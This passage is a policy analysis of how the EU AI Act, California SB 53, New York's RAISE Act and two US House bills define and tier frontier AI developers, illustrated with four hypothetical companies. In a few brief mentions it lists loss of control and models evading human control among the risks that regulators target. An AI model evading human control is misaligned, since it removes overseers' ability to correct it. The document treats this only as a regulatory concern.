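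Trahan's November rewrite doesn't seem to have changed any of this. Besides the change to preemption, Lau and colleagues relay a report that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Neither they nor Broadband Breakfast mention the tiers, but that is weak evidence that the tiers are unchanged, because the full text had not appeared by late November. Until it does, the July figures are the only ones in legislative language.

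### What changes when spending replaces revenue

Rep. Scott Franklin (R-Florida), a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would leave smaller innovators alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This spending test would also change which large companies have the heavier duties.

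A laboratory that sells $30 million of services a year and spends $800 million a year on AI is an ordinary frontier developer in California. The FRONTIER Act would class it as a large one, because over three years it has $90 million in revenue and $2.4 billion in AI spending. A retailer with $40 billion in annual sales that spends $300 million on AI over three years, most of it on one frontier model, is a large frontier developer in California but would be an ordinary one under the FRONTIER Act.

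But the revenue minimum leaves a gap. A laboratory could spend $5 billion building a model only for its own research, sell nothing, and remain in the lightest tier under both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, unless an affiliate had enough revenue. This seems wrong for the FRONTIER Act, which covers the dangers of using a model inside the company. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford lawyers and auditors, but a company that has spent $5 billion on a model can afford them too.

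Spending is also harder to measure than revenue, which companies already report in their accounts. The bill counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. It does so even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its books, so a firm that buys $1 billion of chips to train models can't delay reaching the threshold by depreciating them. But the list doesn't include running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide the cost, and the definition gives no method for that.

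The definition also covers AI of any kind, so a carmaker's work on self-driving would count toward the $1 billion if the carmaker had also trained one frontier model. A company with a small general-purpose program could therefore still reach the threshold. Security and evaluation count too, so spending more on safety moves a company closer to the tier with heavier duties, though the effect is probably small at this scale.

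Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, counts only revenue from the AI system itself, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would not count. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and that earned an operator offering it to others at least $500 million in the previous year. This excludes a new system for its first year on the market, however capable it is, unless officials treat it as a version of an older one.

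### Affiliates and the calendar

Without an affiliate rule, a large company could avoid the money test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales whose parent company has $3 billion in sales is therefore a large frontier developer. Sales by other companies under the same parent also count.

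The definition sets no percentage of shares that amounts to control, which matters because AI companies often have large minority investors. If a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory with $100 million in sales, the laboratory's tier depends on whether the stake, along with any board seats or veto rights, gives the investor control. The formula also doesn't specify when the affiliation has to exist. If a parent sells its laboratory in June, the two were affiliates during the year that counts but no longer are, and lawyers could argue either way about whether to include the parent's revenue.

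Taken literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. Under the July text, an affiliate is an entity that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". This is probably a drafting mistake, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the tiers only as "measured with affiliates". But a company with $1 billion or more at stake in the calculation would have good reason to argue for the literal reading until Congress corrected the text.

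The states measure revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a change in revenue affects a developer's status only in the following year. If a developer takes in $300 million in 2026 and $1.2 billion in 2027, it remains an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027 and becomes large on January 1, 2028, probably before its 2027 accounts are final. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises companies approaching the thresholds to build their compliance systems well in advance. A developer whose revenue falls from $600 million one year to $100 million the next stays large until the end of the second year.

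The FRONTIER Act's window moves forward every month, so a fast-growing company would enter the large tier sooner. It would have to publish its framework within 90 days of first qualifying, or within a year of the bill becoming law if that came later. Leaving the tier would take longer. Suppose a developer with enough revenue spends $100 million a month on AI for one year and then stops. Its spending reaches $1 billion after ten months, and it becomes large on the first day of the eleventh. It stays large until the end of the thirty-ninth month, because until then the window still contains at least ten of the twelve months of spending. The company would therefore have the heavier duties for more than two years after its last payment, which is defensible if it still operates the models it built with the money but rather harsh if it has shut the program down.

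### Regulating the company instead of the model

All these rules use money to narrow a group already selected by compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting with the company instead. Its sample statute has no compute test and applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's large tier uses the same number, but over three years and for AI of any kind, so a company would reach it much sooner.

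Part of their argument is that compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered. They also expect it to become harder to decide what counts toward a threshold. For example, a developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below the threshold because of it. A legislature would have to decide whether the successor is covered because the earlier model was. Two states with nearly identical statutes could decide differently, and the same model would then be a frontier model in only one of them.

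Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the most serious risks don't belong to any single model, a problem that a better way of counting would not solve. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. One of a company's models might be a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker one has that knowledge. Rules that apply model by model can miss the risk of the two combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

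Basing the rule on the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a duty to publish a report for each new one depends on a legal judgment about which ones are new. Under a company-based rule, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

SB 53 already works partly this way. Compute and revenue determine who counts as a large developer, but the frontier AI framework that the developer must publish covers company-wide matters such as security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this mixture a possible "intermediate step". It addresses many risks that lie outside any one model, but it keeps the compute threshold's errors about which companies to cover. Their sample statute would cover a company that spent $5 billion in a year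 on a family of models that each took 5 × 10^25 operations, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would.

One objection to a spending threshold is that companies would split their spending among several legal entities to stay under it. Supporters answer that courts and regulators can already treat such entities as one company, for example through common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This answer is convincing, and a well-drafted affiliate rule would settle most cases without a court.

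The other objection is that a company test misses dangerous models from small companies, and they accept much of it. If cheap models well behind the frontier became able to help with a biological weapon, they think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, because the newest systems would bring new risks, but it would not be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything else.

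How much this concession matters depends on the harm. Theft of company secrets and internal misuse of a powerful model are mostly dangers at companies that spend heavily, because they have the most capable systems. The harm from an outsider misusing a released model doesn't depend on the developer's finances. SB 53's list of catastrophic harms includes both kinds, yet a developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a plan for preventing either. The EU would require a risk assessment from that developer, and also from a start-up a hundredth of its size that might have only a few people to do the work.

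## The capability test, and how each definition can be changed

Training compute and revenue measure a model's capability only indirectly. Of the frontier laws enacted so far, only the EU AI Act includes capability in its definition. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its provider can argue that the model isn't capable enough for the top tier. The Commission can also place a capable model in that tier even if it is below the threshold.

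### What the EU measures a model against

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model enters the top tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have them.

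The EU definition compares a model with the most capable models of its day, not with a list of dangerous abilities or a fixed pass mark. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that it expects this standard to change as capabilities increase. A model as good as GPT-4 would have met the standard in the spring of 2023 but would fall well short today, although people could do as much with it as before.

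This design works well if the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, because those appear first in the newest models. It works less well for a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, because a model keeps that ability after competitors overtake it. The EU is worried about both. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and large-scale manipulation among the systemic risks that providers must address.

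Read literally, Article 51 also puts some models below the 10^25 threshold in the top tier. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would qualify as soon as it matched the best models available, and the duty to notify depends on capabilities too. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats compute as the only trigger for notification until it adopts official benchmarks. In its published answers to common questions, it doesn't expect providers below 10^25 to notify or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model.

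That is sensible, because a company can't easily prove that its model matches "the most advanced models" when nobody has settled how to measure them. But neither document binds the courts, so the company would rely on the Commission's practice rather than the Act's text.

### How a provider contests the top tier

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can use the two-week notice it owes the Commission, normally before training starts, to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but something else about it removes the risk.

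The second argument is unlikely to succeed. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safety measures as a reason. In its view, a model that is safe because of its safeguards still presents a systemic risk, which the provider is managing. A provider would have to show that a general-purpose model as capable as the world's best would be harmless without safeguards, and it is hard to think of such a model.

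The first argument is more promising. Under the guidelines, a start-up that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations should provide whatever it knows about the model's achieved or expected abilities, including benchmark scores. Before training, those scores have to be forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the results of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

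The start-up bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. The start-up's total is twice the threshold but only a twenty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26. If the model's forecast scores were also well below those of the leading models, the start-up would have a good case.

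The notice is due when the evidence is weakest. A forecast can be badly wrong, and some models have matched the scores of others trained with several times as much compute. The Commission has reduced this problem slightly. It may consider information that arrives after the notice, and its decision can set conditions for reassessing the model.

The start-up must still assess and limit systemic risks while the Commission considers its objection, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. Before rejecting the objection, the Commission must send the start-up a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the objection, the extra duties end on the day it informs the start-up. For a firm with a few dozen employees, a successful objection that takes a year might save little.

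An acceptance isn't permanent either. The start-up must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might if a large new round of reinforcement learning sharply raised the model's scores. It must also do so if it learns that its original information was substantially incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can separately designate the model.

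Article 52 gives much less detail on models that belonged in the top tier at first but have since fallen behind. Providers can request reassessment if the Commission designated their model under the Act's list of criteria. They have no matching right if the model entered the tier by crossing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, even if five newer generations have overtaken it. The Commission's willingness to consider later information may help some providers, but the omission is strange in a law that defines the tier by comparison with the current frontier.

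### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has seven criteria. Several concern the model's parameters, its training data and the compute used to train it, which officials can also infer from cost, training time or energy use.

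Other criteria cover the model's inputs and outputs and its performance, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, because a fairly small model can be a capable agent.

The remaining criteria are the number of registered end users and market reach. The Annex gives no figure for end users, but the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.

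Suppose a company trains a small model on the output of another developer's much larger one, using 5 × 10^24 operations in all, and signs up 15,000 European businesses. The model used half the threshold amount of compute but meets the reach presumption. That doesn't automatically put it in the top tier, because the presumption applies to only one of the seven criteria and the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment.

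The wording of Article 51 suggests that the Commission could designate the model for its reach alone, since it refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact". The preamble likewise treats significant market impact as an alternative to high capability. The company would answer that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities can't present one however many customers it has. That argument is serious enough that a careful regulator would probably start with a model that is both popular and close to the frontier.

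Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins would remain outside the tier because its range of tasks is too narrow, even though the Annex mentions biological sequences as a kind of input to consider.

When the duties start depends on why the Commission designated the model. Under the Annex XIII criteria, they start when the Commission informs the provider, who had no earlier reason to think the rules applied. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. In that case, the duties date back to when the model met the condition for notification, and the provider risks a fine.

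A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of top-tier models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission seemed not to have published a list or officially confirmed that it had designated any model. Outsiders also can't easily find out whether it has accepted a provider's objection, since Article 52 doesn't require it to publish those decisions.

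Enforcement has started all the same. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission hasn't named the developers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which could give it evidence of capability that doesn't come from the provider.

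### Capability in American definitions

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no counterpart to rebuttal or designation. A developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations can dispute the count or argue that the model is too narrow to be a foundation model, but it can't avoid the definition by showing that the model is weak or harmless. Officials also can't apply the definition to a dangerous model below the threshold.

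Capability matters under these laws once a developer is covered. The FRONTIER Act's July text, for example, requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". This test comes after the compute threshold has excluded most models.

American drafters have tried to write capability into the definition itself. President Biden's 2023 order contained two definitions, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The main one covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had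 added safeguards, a position the Commission later took in Europe.

The second was the temporary threshold of 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Later laws kept only the 10^26 figure.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause was meant to keep the law from going out of date as training methods improved. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly, and the final version replaced the capability clause with the $100 million cost test. That test excluded models that were cheap to train, including capable ones that the clause would have covered.

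California's SB 1047 fixed its standard of comparison in 2024, so the number of models meeting it would have grown every year as training improved. The EU test compares models with the current frontier, so the number meeting it should stay fairly small. California's clause was better suited to a law about a fixed amount of harm, but companies would have had plenty of room to dispute which benchmarks were "commonly used", and benchmarks of general ability are weak evidence of weapons-related ability.

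Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, uses classified benchmarking to test capability. This avoids the errors of a compute threshold because it can include a small model that scores highly and exclude a huge one that scores poorly.

There are good reasons to keep a test of weapons knowledge secret, and a secret cutoff is tolerable in a voluntary program where a company loses nothing by guessing wrong. It would be much harder to defend in a statute with penalties, because a company facing a fine needs to be able to find out which side of the cutoff it is on.

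### Who can change the definitions

Any of these definitions will need revision, and the laws give very different people the power to do it.

| Measure | Who can act | What they can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | The 10^25 threshold, the benchmarks and the Annex XIII criteria | Parliament and the member governments can object |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, in a yearly review | Nothing directly | Can only recommend; the legislature must pass a law |
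| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services, by rule | Details that the statute leaves open | A rule generally can't override the statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, by rule | Thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending | Can raise them but not lower them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials, through classified benchmarking | Which models qualify | Outsiders can't see the cutoff |

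A delegated act lets the Commission amend details of an EU law without the full legislative process. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt one when the thresholds need updating to reflect the state of the art, and it can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold. This is the strongest updating power of the five. In practice, the Commission also decides when a change is necessary, so the duty is less strict than "shall" suggests.

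California's department cannot change the compute threshold itself. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace its thresholds from 2027, but under SB 53 the legislature must pass an amendment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a statute has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and is harder to challenge in court. Amending a statute takes longer, though, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

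New York's position is in between. The institute notes that a regulatory definition can usually clarify a statutory one but not replace it. New York's regulators could therefore decide whether private synthetic data counts toward the 10^26 total, which would determine whether the definition covers some models near that threshold, but they probably couldn't lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with the purpose of the power. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years and publish a decision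 on whether to raise them. An official who concluded that the compute threshold should be lowered to 3 × 10^25 could only tell Congress.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction, which prevents a single official from extending federal regulation to companies that Congress chose not to regulate and lets developers just under the thresholds plan with some confidence. The case is weaker for compute than for the money thresholds. A small company newly covered by a lower compute threshold would have only the lightest duties, because the large tier also requires $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

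The Under Secretary's power to write criteria for a "substantial modification" offers little way around this. The term appears in the compute count, but the bill already lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning there, so the criteria would mostly affect other kinds of change. The bill also defines a substantial modification as a change in how a company deploys an existing frontier model, such as releasing its weights. Such a change takes almost no computing and doesn't help determine whether a model has become a frontier model.

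### Pressure to move Europe's threshold

Calls to change the European figure began before the Commission could enforce the rules. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. They wanted a way to rebut the classification as well, which Article 52 already provides. The Commission planned to brief EU governments in September 2025 and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

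According to LexisNexis, the internal note that listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 put the act on enforcement procedure first and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi said the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years earlier and expected it to be an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable. The AI Omnibus then amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of July 27 still sets the threshold at 10^25. By early December, there was no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

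Delay in raising the threshold burdens the Commission as well as companies. Article 52 treats a successful objection as exceptional, which made sense when nearly every model above the threshold was among the best in the world. Dozens of models are now above it, with many more to come, and most won't match the leaders. If their providers all objected, successful objections would become normal, and officials would have to review individually many models that a higher threshold would exclude automatically.

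Raising the threshold would carry less risk in Europe than in the United States, because the Commission could still designate a capable model that fell below it. If the Commission did not use that power, however, European law would miss such models, as the American statutes do.

### How the definitions could drift apart

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, it would match California's for the first time. Some models would still be covered in only one jurisdiction, because the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data and California may not, and because only the EU lets developers rebut the classification and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The thresholds might also diverge again, because only the EU test is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models and rises as they improve.

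The gap could also grow to a factor of a hundred if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27 and the Commission left the EU's at 10^25. A model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would then be in the EU's top tier but have no federal frontier duties. Because that version of the bill also overrides state law, the developer might have no frontier duties in the United States at all. Under the approach in Trahan's November summary, which lets stricter state laws stand, California's 10^26 threshold would still apply.

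Without a federal law, state definitions could diverge. If California changed its definition on its department's advice and New York and Illinois did not change theirs, the same model could count as a frontier model in California but not in the other two states.

A change would also raise questions about models already on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, an increase in the threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to obligations arising from then on. Article 51 has no such rule. Raising the European threshold would remove the presumption for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but the model's place in the tier formally depends on its capabilities. The delegated act would therefore have to settle whether the provider could stop complying or had to ask the Commission first.

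## Four companies put through every test

The four hypothetical companies below show how the compute, money and capability tests interact. Each sells in the EU, California and New York and has no parent or controlling investor. Their models all write text and handle many kinds of task, so each one is a general-purpose model in the EU and a foundation model in the United States.

New York's definitions are nearly identical to California's, so one result covers both states. New York's law takes effect on January 1. The two federal texts are the June draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. Neither is law, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, so its tiers could change.

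### Company A: a rich laboratory at the frontier

Company A trained its newest model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It took in $20 billion last year and has spent $30 billion on AI over the past three years.

The model's compute is forty times the EU threshold for the top tier. The company could object to the classification, but it can't easily argue that its model is far behind the leaders. The model used nearly as much compute as the largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

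Company A's model used four times California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the company's revenue is forty times the $500 million threshold, so it is a large frontier developer. It has the same status under the June draft, which uses the same two thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, Company A is a very large frontier developer, because last year's revenue alone is four times the $5 billion needed for the top tier and its AI spending is three times the required $10 billion.

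Company A would be in the top tier everywhere even if its compute, revenue and spending were all half as large.

The closest real match with a public estimate is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 also includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Those companies are obvious candidates for the same classification.

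### Company B: a small laboratory between the two thresholds

Company B's model used 5 × 10^25 operations, and the company took in $90 million last year.

Company B's model was trained with five times the compute of the European threshold, so it is presumed to carry systemic risk regardless of the company's size. This puts Company B in the same tier as Company A, with less than half a percent of its revenue. Company B has a better chance of rebutting the presumption because its model used an eighth of the compute of Company A's, but being so far above the threshold would still make that hard.

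Every American definition excludes Company B on compute, the first test. Its estimated compute is half the threshold, and even a true figure 30% higher would be only 6.5 × 10^25. If its revenue rose to $90 billion and the model stayed the same, it would still have no frontier duties in the United States.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a close match on compute, but OpenAI isn't small. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, fits better on company size. Epoch AI treats it as known to have passed 10^25 operations, along with the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and places Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B just under that threshold.

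Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs only to about mid-2025, so nearly every model on it gets the extra time, but a new model from a company like B would not.

### Company C: heavy spending and few customers

Company C trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It had $40 million in revenue last year. Over three years, it had $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI. Each of the four sets of rules classifies the company differently.

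In the EU it is in the top tier, at twenty times the threshold.

In California, the company is a frontier developer because its compute is twice the threshold, but it isn't a large one because its $40 million in annual revenue is far below the $500 million cutoff. It must report incidents and publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a frontier AI framework or summarize its risk assessments.

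The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have excluded the company because its revenue last year was below the $50 million minimum.

The FRONTIER Act would put Company C in the large tier. Its $60 million over 36 months passes the $50 million minimum, and its spending is twice the required $1 billion. In seven weeks, the same two sponsors went from proposing no duties for Company C to proposing a published framework and an annual outside audit.

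The federal results could also easily change. If the company had lost one $15 million contract during the three years, it would be in the FRONTIER Act's lightest tier. If it had earned $15 million more last year, the June draft would have covered it. California's result would be the same in either case.

Company C's $2 billion also matters, because training a model above 10^26 operations doesn't by itself require $1 billion. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes roughly 112 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which costs about $340 million at an assumed $3 an hour. A laboratory that trained the same model and did little else could remain an ordinary frontier developer under the bill.

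No public estimate identifies a real Company C. Well-funded laboratories with little revenue exist, but Epoch counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so a laboratory that has released almost nothing wouldn't appear in its counts.

### Company D: a retailer that trains an open model further

Company D is a retailer with $8 billion in annual revenue and $300 million in AI spending over three years. It downloads an open model, whose weights anyone can copy, that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The retailer trains the model further with 2 × 10^25 operations and uses it to serve customers. The two training stages total 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

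**In the EU,** the other company remains the model's only provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, and the retailer used 2 × 10^25. This result is slightly odd, because the retailer used twice the compute that would put a new model in the top tier.

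The result also assumes that the retailer knows the original model's training compute. If it can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the retailer exceeds six times over. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the modified model would then be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, as the original was. The retailer would go from having no model duties to the top tier of duties because another company hadn't published its training compute.

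The retailer might be able to estimate how many operations the original training run took. The downloaded weights reveal how many parameters the model has, but the usual formula also requires the amount of training text, which developers don't always disclose. A rough estimate may be enough, because the retailer stays outside as long as the original run took at least 6 × 10^25 operations.

**In California,** the answer depends on how two definitions fit together. The California Legislature defined a frontier model's compute to include "the original training run" and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not require the developer to have trained the preceding model itself. On this reading, the total includes the other company's operations and comes to 1.1 × 10^26, so the retailer has a frontier model.

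The definition of a frontier developer is narrower. It covers a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The retailer used 2 × 10^25 operations and the other company used 9 × 10^25, so neither meets the threshold alone. Read literally, the two definitions would leave a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would owe any duties because the duties fall on developers.

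The literal reading is probably better, but it has a serious weakness. A corporate group could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in one subsidiary, add 2 × 10^25 in another, and have no duties under SB 53, because the law's affiliate rule applies to revenue and not to compute. To prevent this, a court could point out that the developer definition refers back to the model definition, which includes the original run. If the retailer is covered, its revenue immediately makes it a large frontier developer. It might still avoid coverage by showing that it had narrowed the model to shopping tasks, since a foundation model has to be designed for general output.

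The FRONTIER Act repeats the phrase about a preceding foundation model. In the July text, its developer definition drops the words "has used" and covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That wording slightly favors covering the retailer. But the retailer's $300 million in AI spending is well under $1 billion, so it would be an ordinary frontier developer at most.

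The June draft's wording supports the opposite conclusion. It counts the original training run and the changes that "the developer of such model applies to such model", which suggests that the same developer must do both. The retailer is therefore probably not covered, but if a court disagreed, its revenue would make it a large developer.

The European and Californian results would both reverse if the retailer had started from a smaller model. Llama-3 70B, for example, was trained with just under 10^25 operations. The retailer's own 2 × 10^25 operations would be about twice that, so in the EU it would become the provider of a top-tier model. In California, the combined total would be about 3 × 10^25, which is outside the definition on any reading.

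Real cases like this are probably rare. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet its one-third test at the time, and it described the test as primarily forward-looking.

### The results side by side

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue | Top tier | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
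| B: 5 × 10^25 operations, $90 million revenue | Top tier, unless its objection succeeds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| C: 2 × 10^26 operations, $40 million revenue, $2 billion AI spending | Top tier | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| D: adds 2 × 10^25 to another company's 9 × 10^25 | Not a provider if it can learn or estimate the original compute; otherwise top tier | Unsettled: large frontier developer or not covered | Probably not covered | Unsettled: frontier developer or not covered |

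The European definition is the widest for companies that train and sell their own models, because it has the lowest compute threshold and no financial test. But SB 53 can cover companies that the EU rules don't, because it applies once training starts, while the EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. If Company C used its model only for its own research, it would be a frontier developer in California and probably have no duties in Europe.

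The June draft is the narrowest, with only Company A certain to be covered.

Company D is the only one whose classification depends on an unsettled reading of a statute. New York's regulators could probably settle the question there by rule, but in California a court or the legislature would have to. The retailer can avoid the problem by training with no more than 10^25 operations. The combined total would then not exceed 10^26, and California's definition wouldn't apply on either reading. To be safe in Europe as well, without knowing the original compute, it would have to stay under about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of what it planned.

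## Testing and audit duties

Every definition covers Company A, the laboratory with $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, so its case shows how much the duties differ for one model. Suppose the company notifies the European Commission on January 11, 2027, trains the model over the following months and plans a worldwide release on September 1.

The laws and bills require several kinds of checking. An evaluation measures what the model can do, such as whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own safety procedures, and an auditor can do most of it without access to the model. An adequacy assessment judges whether those procedures are good enough. The EU relies mainly on evaluations and Illinois on audits, while the FRONTIER Act would require audits, plus adequacy assessments for the biggest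 companies.

### Evaluations before a European release

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of top-tier models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also do adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and document the results. The next clause, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, requires them to assess and reduce risks from developing, selling and using the model.

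Article 55 doesn't name any particular test. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code presents the chapter as a guide to showing compliance, but states that following it isn't conclusive evidence. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

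If Company A has signed, it must confirm its safety framework by February 8, four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets trigger points, such as a set amount of training compute or a new stage of development, at which the company runs quick, often automated evaluations.

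Before September 1, the company must also complete a full assessment. The company must identify the systemic risks the model could pose, test for each one, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior. They can range from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

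The company judges whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers it defines itself. The tiers must be based on capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, the first tier might cover models that speed up a trained biologist's work, and the second might cover models that can guide a novice through the whole process. The framework describes which safeguards each tier needs. The company must leave a safety margin, partly because tests often fail to bring out everything a model can do. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company has to hold the model back or restrict it.

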